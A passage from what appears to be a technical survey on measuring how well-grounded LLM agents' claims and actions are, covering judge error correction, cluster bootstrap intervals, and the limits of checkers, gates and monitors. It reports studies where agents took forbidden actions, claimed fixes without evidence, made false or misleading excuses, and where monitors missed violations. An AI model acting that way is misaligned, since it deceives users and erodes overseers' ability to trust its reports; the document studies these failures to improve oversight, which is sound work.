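With 1,000 checked claims and a labelled set of 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims, the example's 8.2% has a 95% interval of about 3% to 13%. Nearly four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity. Under the allocation rule that Lee and colleagues derive, the labelled set should have about five supported claims for every unsupported one. With the same 200 labels, this reduces the margin of error from 5.2 to about 4.4 percentage points.

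### When does the correction fail?

The formula gives a negative answer if the flagged rate is below 1 − specificity, which can happen by chance when the true rate is low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such estimates to zero. This is sensible for a single estimate, but it reduces only underestimates. In simulations of COVID-19 antibody surveys, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that this method overestimated the true rate on average when that rate was at most 5% and specificity was at most 0.95. It is therefore better to keep negative values until after averaging over many agents or weeks.

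*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which the LLM judge raised no flags, and notes that no reweighting can recover a true rate from a batch with no flags. The judge's measured sensitivity was about 0.2, so the lack of flags was weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong. Correcting a flagged rate for sensitivity also requires both to use the same unit, but here sensitivity was measured over failure patterns and the flagged rate over turns.

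The correction is also unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is close to zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026), because a small error in the inputs then causes a large error in the corrected rate.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction works even if the labelled set has a different true rate from the claims being measured, provided the checker's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. They may not be the same when we compare agents. Suppose two agents both have a true rate of 10%, but one writes so confidently that the checker catches only 60% of its unsupported claims instead of 90%. Correcting both with a sensitivity of 0.90 gives 10% for the plainer agent and 6.5% for the confident one. The judges that Advani tested gave failed runs lower failure scores when the agent sounded successful, so it seems worth labelling some claims from each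 agent.

### Why should we resample whole runs?

The variance formula above treats claims as independent, but claims from one run usually aren't. An agent that misreads a delivery date may also get the arrival day, the insurance period and the refund deadline wrong. A standard formula for grouped samples divides the number of claims by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of claims per run and r is the correlation between claims in the same run. With 20 claims per run and a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 claims carry about as much information as 208 independent ones.

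A method called the cluster bootstrap allows for this without having to estimate the correlation:

1. Draw as many runs as there are in the data, at random and with replacement, keeping all the claims from each run together.
2. Compute the rate from the runs drawn, counting a run twice if it came up twice.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% interval.

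With the shop's five runs, one draw might be A, A, B, D and E, which gives 4 unsupported claims out of 66, or 6%. Another might be B, C, C, D and E, which gives 6 out of 34, or 18%. Five runs are too few for a reliable interval, but the gap between these draws shows how much the 10% depends on which runs we collected.

Resampling single claims would make the interval too narrow. In one case, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) couldn't resample by prompt because the researchers had kept only the total for 670 outputs from 52 prompts. They computed the interval as though they had 52 observations. For a rate of 10%, the margin is then about 8 percentage points, compared with about 2 for 670 observations.

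If several runs attempt the same task, the tasks are the natural groups. For teams of agents, *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) resamples runs first and then the agents within each run. The same procedure can account for checker error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resamples whole papers, draws new values for sensitivity and specificity each time, and applies the correction to every draw.

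To compare two agents on the same tasks, we should use the same resampled tasks for both and compute the difference within each resample, so that hard tasks affect both agents equally. *trajectory-judge* (2026) does this when comparing LLM judges. It also deals with rates of exactly zero, for which every resample gives zero and the interval has no width. An exact binomial interval is better for such rates. If none of 50 independent runs contains an unsupported claim, the upper limit of that interval is about 7%.

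### An audit of simulated users

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) provides a large example of these choices. Its test, Thinkingbox, has agents handle business requests from a simulated user, a language model instructed to state only facts from its brief or the conversation. If the simulated user invents an order number, the agent may fail because of that error, so the researchers audited the simulated user's statements.

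The researchers selected 1,000 combinations of task and attempt number, covering 433 tasks, and collected the matching conversations from 15 sets of runs. The simulator wrote 19,390 replies across 9,157 of the 15,000 conversations. A reply counted as ungrounded if it contradicted the available evidence or made an unsupported material claim, but not if it only added harmless detail. A claim was material if accepting it could change who or what the agent acted on, whether something was authorised, the state of the work, an important value or the correct next step.

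Two LLM judges labelled each reply and debated their disagreements for up to five rounds. They classified 6.33% of replies as ungrounded. Of the conversations with labelled replies, 9.77% contained at least one ungrounded reply.

Two people then reviewed 120 replies without seeing the judges' labels, 60 classed as ungrounded and 60 as grounded. Both agreed with all 60 grounded labels, but one confirmed only 32 of the ungrounded labels and the other only 30. The reviewers agreed with each other on 114 of the 120 replies, so reviewer carelessness probably doesn't explain the difference.

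The sample gives the share of correct labels among flags and among passes, not sensitivity and specificity. We can estimate the true rate by weighting the two groups by their size. If about half the flagged replies and none of the passed replies were ungrounded, the rate was a little over 3%, half the published figure. But the 60 correct passes are also compatible with an error rate of up to 6% among passed replies. Since these make up 93% of the total, such errors could add more than five percentage points to the estimate. Reviewing more of the passed replies would narrow the estimate most.

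The audit's rate also depended on which agent the simulator was talking to. The same simulator gave ungrounded replies 23.9% of the time with GPT-5.2 as the agent and 0.4% of the time with Qwen3.6-27B. An agent that asks for details missing from the brief may give the simulator more chances to invent them. Li and colleagues didn't have people check the labels separately for each agent, so part of the gap could come from how the judges labeled the replies.

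### Does a repeated invention count again?

The audit treated everything said earlier in the conversation as evidence. If the simulator invented an order number, the first mention was ungrounded, but later mentions could count as grounded because the number was already in the conversation. The agent's own messages also counted as evidence, so if the simulator agreed with an agent's wrong guess, the simulator's statement could count as grounded too.

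Suppose a simulated user sends five replies. It invents an order number in the first, repeats it in the next three, and writes only "thanks" in the last. Counting first introductions gives one ungrounded reply in five, or 20%. Cumulative counting, which also includes every reply that relies on the invented number, gives 80%.

Counting only first introductions shows how often a speaker invents something, and repeating an invention when asked again doesn't inflate the count. Cumulative counting shows how much of the conversation depends on inventions, which matters more to someone reading it. It is harder because the checker has to trace each claim to its origin and stop counting it if someone later finds real evidence for it. For agents, it makes sense to report both, because counting only first introductions would record a guess that an agent saved to memory and repeated for a month as a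 single mistake.

The counting rule also affects trends. The ungrounded rate rose from 5.72% in the simulator's first replies to 7.24% in its second, then fluctuated. Because repeated ungrounded statements could pass the check, this pattern can't show whether false information was building up.

### Agents that say little

An agent can get a perfect score by reporting almost nothing. Suppose a customer needs 20 facts about an order. One agent reports two, both supported, so its unsupported-assertion rate is 0%. Another reports 18 with support and adds one unsupported claim, for a rate of 1/19, or 5.3%. Most customers would prefer the second agent. We can measure the difference with

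supported-fact recall = required facts reported with support / required facts,

which is 10% for the first agent and 90% for the second. Someone has to list the required facts before the runs begin. The list also exposes padding, where an agent lowers its rate by adding trivial supported claims such as "you contacted us today".

Hu and colleagues also report task success alongside leakage, since an agent that calls no tools leaks nothing. Their success score combines whether the agent reached the requested outcome, how many of the expected steps it completed, and how many required facts it delivered to the right tools. On their synthetic tasks, nine agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for success, and between 19 and 28 on a leakage index where 0 is best and 100 is worst. Even agents that did nearly all the work therefore passed on a good deal of information they shouldn't have.

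The researchers also multiply success by one minus leakage to get a single score, but they advise against using it alone. An agent with 97% success and a leakage index of 28 would score about 70, as would one with 86% success and an index of 19.

### Measuring the steps before the answer

An agent's final claims don't show whether it looked for evidence properly or stopped too soon. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces SeekBench, which scores each step an agent takes as it searches for answers to factual questions. Experts labelled 190 runs to develop the scoring scheme, and GPT-4.1-mini then applied it to 28,493 runs. All the agents were based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024.

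SeekBench has three measures. Groundedness is the share of an agent's reasoning steps that the retrieved evidence supports, averaged over runs. Recovery is the share of runs that have reached clear and sufficient evidence by a given turn. A run also counts as recovered if its answer is correct, even if that answer was a lucky guess. Calibration compares the timing of the agent's answers with an ideal policy of answering only when the evidence is good.

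The untrained model, with a few worked examples in its prompt, had the highest groundedness score, 0.27. It scored higher than every agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The scored steps include plans and assessments of what is missing, so 0.27 doesn't mean that 73% of the agents' claims were unsupported. Plans scored below 0.2 for every agent, while one trained agent scored 0.63 on steps that summarised evidence.

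| Agents | Answered without ever having good evidence | Had good evidence but gave no answer | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| With worked examples | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% | 0.309 |

Training greatly reduced the share of answers given without good evidence, at the cost of more runs that had good evidence and no answer. The combined calibration error hardly changed. For each run, it is

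Σ P(k) × |P(answer | k) − ideal(k)|,

where k is the quality of the evidence, P(k) is the share of turns with that quality, and ideal(k) is 1 for good evidence and 0 otherwise. Consider an agent that has poor evidence for five turns and then answers on the fifth anyway. It answered on one of five turns when it should never have answered, so its error is 0.2. Another agent finds good evidence on the fourth turn, searches once more to be sure, and answers on the fifth. It answered on only half of its two turns with good evidence, so its error is 2/5 × 1/2, which is also 0.2. The formula treats a baseless answer and one extra search as equally bad, so the two columns in the middle of the table are more informative than the combined score.

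These measures have some connection with truth, but most answers given with good evidence were still wrong. The trained agents, which are small models, were correct 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when the evidence was poor.

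## What can a checker not decide from the information it has?

Better models and more labelled examples can reduce a checker's errors, but some errors will remain because the checker doesn't have enough information to decide. Suppose two versions of the seller's agent open the buyer's private file, which lists a limit of 900, and both write, "You can pay 900." One repeats whatever figure the file lists, while the other ignores the file and tells every buyer 900. Only the first one's statement is epistemic leakage, but the two logs are identical.

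### The basic limit

A checker's verdict depends only on the information it receives. If two runs produce the same log but only one has the property being checked, such as a leak, the checker can't reliably be right about both. Choosing at random doesn't help. If the checker flags the log with probability p, it wrongly flags the run without the leak with probability p and misses the leak in the other run with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

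Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, gives the general condition. Let q(z) be what the checker sees of run z, and let f(z) be 1 if the run has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A rule h that is always right, so that

f(z) = h(q(z)),

exists if and only if runs that look the same always have the same value of f. The argument above shows why the condition is necessary. It is also sufficient, because h can then give each view the answer that all its runs share. This proves that a perfect rule exists, but not that anyone can compute it.

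More often, two kinds of run look similar but not identical. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses a standard statistical result to show that for any share of violations a checker misses, there is a minimum share of innocent actions it must wrongly block. Combining several judges that read the same log may bring a checker closer to this minimum, but going below it requires more information.

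### The agent, the gate and the auditor

Huang applies the condition to three viewpoints. One example is a phone company's rule that the agent must not restore a line once a record has shown that its contract has ended.

| Viewpoint | What it sees | What it can settle | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | The text it has received and written so far | Whether a record has shown an ended contract | Whether that record is up to date |
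| A gate before each action | The same text and the proposed action | Whether this restoration breaks the rule | Whether the agent will run a test after this repair |
| An auditor | The complete log | Whether the agent ever ran the test | Whether the contract had really ended |

A gate has less information than an auditor and also less power, since it can only refuse. Ray gives the example of a policy that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When the agent proposes the payment, a run that will include the confirmation looks the same as one that won't, so the gate may permit a violation by allowing the payment or stop a legitimate run by refusing it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) found that the failures left after adding such a gate were omissions, because a gate can't force the agent to take the right action. Similarly, a gate on messages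 can block "the refund is complete", but it can't make the agent mention a step that failed.

The auditor sees what happened later, and sometimes sees facts that the agent never had. Four of the twenty rules in Huang's study used the benchmark's record of what was wrong with the customer's phone. An agent could break one of these rules without being able to know that it applied, so a violation doesn't show that the agent ignored its evidence.

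Even with a complete log, a checker can't tell whether a company's database was out of date unless something in the log bears on that. The log also has to record the right things. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling*, show that a checker can't determine whether agents' work was justified from a graph showing only which agents interacted.

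A counterfactual test could distinguish the two seller's agents, but Huang notes that such tests compare runs, so no formula about a single run can express them.

### Four checks on the same 456 runs

Huang tested how several checks combine on 456 published runs of tau2-bench's telecom tasks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, as the agent. There were 114 tasks with four runs each. The study asks whether each action had support as well as whether it broke a rule. For an action a, the condition is

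grounded(a) ≡ ⟨arg(a)⟩ G_dep standing.

This formula applies the dependency-map check to actions. arg(a) is the argument that the agent should take action a next, and the angle brackets require that such an argument exists. The rest of the formula requires that the argument and everything it depends on still stand.

In one run, the agent read that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 GB and told them that plenty of data was left. It then sold them another gigabyte for $2. It had checked the usage and the price, and the top-up was within the size limit, so it broke none of the rules. But the action isn't grounded, because the argument for a top-up depends on the claim that the data has run out, which the agent's own readings contradict.

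To keep a language model's reading errors out of the results, Huang replaced the dependency map in this experiment with two fixed tests:

- If the agent says at the end that the fault is fixed, its own diagnostic must have returned a healthy result after its last change.
- If the agent sells a top-up, it must first have read that the allowance was used up.

The other methods were the benchmark's own scoring, a program that checked the rules, and a warning monitor trained to predict benchmark failures from the early part of a run.

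| Method, in the order added | Runs it flagged | Runs only it flagged | Total flagged so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 231 | 7 | 231 |
| Rule checker | 338 | 95 | 391 |
| Support check | 117 | 5 | 401 |
| Warning monitor | 183 | 6 | 407 |

The rule checker added the most. Agents restored a line after seeing an ended contract in 30 of the 32 runs where that rule applied, and the benchmark passed 22 of those 30. In one of these runs, the task required only that the agent transfer the customer to a human, which it did.

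The support check found no healthy diagnostic to support 123 of the 181 closing claims of a fix. Such a claim can still be true if the repair worked. These results show that even two simple tests can find failures that the benchmark rewards, but they don't show how well a full dependency map would perform. A model, not a person, audited the two tests.

The monitor's contribution is weaker evidence. It detected 161 of the 231 benchmark failures but none of the 30 forbidden restorations, because most such restorations were scored as successes in its training data. The six runs that only the monitor flagged had passed the benchmark, so they were false alarms according to the labels used to train it.

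The total also depends on which rules count. Huang left out a formatting rule that agents broke in 452 runs, which forbids putting prose and a tool call in the same message. Including it would have flagged almost every run.

No method flagged the remaining 49 runs. They may still violate the policy, because each method detects only particular failures. The support check, for example, tests only claims of a fix and sales of data. An agent that invented a refund policy could pass it, and would also pass the other methods if no rule covered the invention and the task ended as expected.

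Finding no violations of a rule gives only limited assurance that agents follow it. In 456 runs across 114 tasks, agents never broke the rule against making several tool calls in one message. Treating the tasks as the independent units gives a 95% upper limit of about 2.6% on the violation rate. Treating all the runs as independent would give 0.66%, which is too optimistic.

Huang therefore keeps a ledger that lists each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. A gate that refuses to restore a line after its contract is recorded as ended would have blocked all 30 violations. That rule is unmet without the gate and established with it, provided every call goes through the gate and the gate keeps the relevant history. The stricter rule against restoring a line whose contract has actually ended is unaddressed in both systems, because none of the methods has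 access to the contract's true state.

### When should an agent look or ask?

An agent faces the same limit as its checkers. Zhao and colleagues propose a standard for when it may act on a request. Every claim that the action relies on must meet at least one of these conditions:

- The agent's observations show that the claim is true.
- The agent has raised the question with the user, who has settled it or approved the action anyway.
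- The agent has told the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

Their main experiment used 16 kinds of request for an irreversible action, such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation. The researchers varied what the search returned and counted how often agents acted. When two records matched, the user's words fitted both equally well.

| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Three newest Claude and GPT models |
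|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the second | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

When a count is available, the agent has the information it needs, and a more careful agent can use it. The newest models opened the second record in every run with a count. More reasoning also helped an older model, gpt-oss-120b, which opened the second record in under 10% of runs at low reasoning effort and over 90% at high effort. At high effort, it acted in fewer than 5% of runs.

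More care can't help in the same way when nothing the agent sees indicates a second reservation. Whether there are one or two reservations, the agent starts from the same request, chooses its first step in the same way and gets the same kind of result. Its next step therefore has the same probabilities in both cases, as does every later step until it acts or asks a question. Zhao and colleagues prove that any added check, such as a warning in the prompt, must then reduce wrong and correct cancellations by the same amount.

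The experiment fits this result. The researchers added an instruction to stop and ask whenever a description matches several records. When the search gave the number of matches, the instruction cut the earlier agents' rate of acting from 54% to 9%. When the search returned only the first match, the instruction made most agents act less often even when there was only one reservation, and no agent's rate differed by more than 9 percentage points between one reservation and two.

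### Changing what the tools return

The missing information can come from the user or from a better tool. Zhao and colleagues tested several tools in tau-bench, an earlier customer-service benchmark. They added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person asking for help. The original search tool returns whichever matching customer comes first in the database. When that was the wrong customer, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth.

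The table shows the earlier agents' results when the simulated user knew her street address, averaged over both database orders where order mattered.

| Search tool | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's details | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the first match | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Returns every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Returns every match with the street partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
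| Returns an account only if the street matches | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

When only one customer had that name, agents completed 66.0% of the tasks. Returning every match reduced the errors but also gave the agents another person's data. Hiding part of the address left the street names visible, and the agent named the other customer's street in nearly two-thirds of the relevant conversations. The third column doesn't count these disclosures. The street check avoided them, but its zeros follow from its design and assume an honest user, since anyone who knew the address could pass it. The researchers didn't compare the check with telling agents to ask for the street.

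This problem also occurs outside benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues used a model to review 418 search tools, including many for working agents. Outside the benchmarks, about two in five of the tools that cap their results gave no sign that more records might exist. The researchers chose the servers and toolkits by hand, so this fraction isn't an estimate for all tools.

Telling the agent that more results exist may not be enough, either. In the session logs studied in *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026), agents never requested the second part of a shortened result. It therefore seems safer to put competing records where the agent will see them, or to have the tool check a detail that distinguishes them. If the tool also reported the total number of results, a checker could tell from the log whether the agent had any basis for saying "the customer has one booking."

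### True statements that mislead

Suppose the seller's agent writes, "The camera passed its last inspection," but leaves out that someone dropped the camera the following week. If the log contains the inspection report, the statement is true and supported. A support check passes it because it doesn't test for omissions.

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) sets up a situation that encourages such statements. Agents assign tasks for four employees of a simulated company. Two of the employees have told friends privately that they avoid a colleague, Bob, because of harassment, but one of the two has to work with him. Their agents can read these messages, are told to keep them private, and are repeatedly asked for reasons.

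Across seven open-weight models, 135 of 140 agents tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Of these, 41 made false claims, such as that their employee was well prepared for the other task. Another 66 made no specific false claim but gave some other true consideration as their reason. The remaining 28 did neither, and most of them declined to explain. A checker that tested only whether each stated fact was supported would miss the 66 agents who misled with true statements, a larger group than the 41 who made false claims.

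Another experiment gave one agent a ready-made excuse. A colleague asked for a meeting at 4 p.m., and then Bob proposed the same time, his only free slot. In 8 of 10 runs, GPT-5.6 sol presented the first meeting as a fixed commitment that ruled out working with Bob. The calendar would support the statement that the employee was busy at 4 p.m. But when the employee had no reason to avoid Bob, agents usually suggested moving the other meeting. Comparing the two sets of runs revealed the excuse, which checking the calendar could not have done.

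All these results come from one scenario. The true reason was confidential, so the agents had few good options, and many people in that position would also give a tactful partial reason. It seems better to report this kind of misdirection separately than to call the true statements unsupported.

Other people can also select the facts that an agent sees. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on sets of posts selected and arranged to suggest a rumour. Each post was consistent with the source records, but together the posts didn't establish the rumour. In one case, posts placed a police officer at the start of an attack and later reported his death, and the model concluded that he was the first victim. Twelve of the models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. Acceptance stayed above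 50% after a majority vote of five agents or a review by another model, because the agents and the reviewer all relied on the same posts.

These conclusions are unsupported, so a strict check of the evidence as a whole should reject them. The researchers tested a simpler monitor, which warns the agent when the posts strongly suggest a claim but no single post establishes it. Agents' accuracy rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points, though some of the gain may have come from a new option to answer "uncertain". Sometimes several posts together establish a claim that no single post does, and the monitor found direct support in only 38.8% of the sets built around true claims, so it probably gave many unnecessary warnings.

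A checker can't discover facts that never reached the agent, even if it examines the agent's evidence as a whole. Suppose a shop has 40 reviews of a camera but gives the agent only the five best. The agent reports, "All five reviews I was given are positive." Its log would be the same if the shop had only those five reviews, so a checker limited to the log can't determine whether any reviews are missing.

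People who judge company reports also can't always tell from a passage alone whether it is misleading. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) includes passages that aren't false on their own but mislead investors. For example, a company might credit its growth to customer demand without mentioning that it had recorded some sales too early. To recognise such cases, the annotators compared each passage with evidence from enforcement actions.
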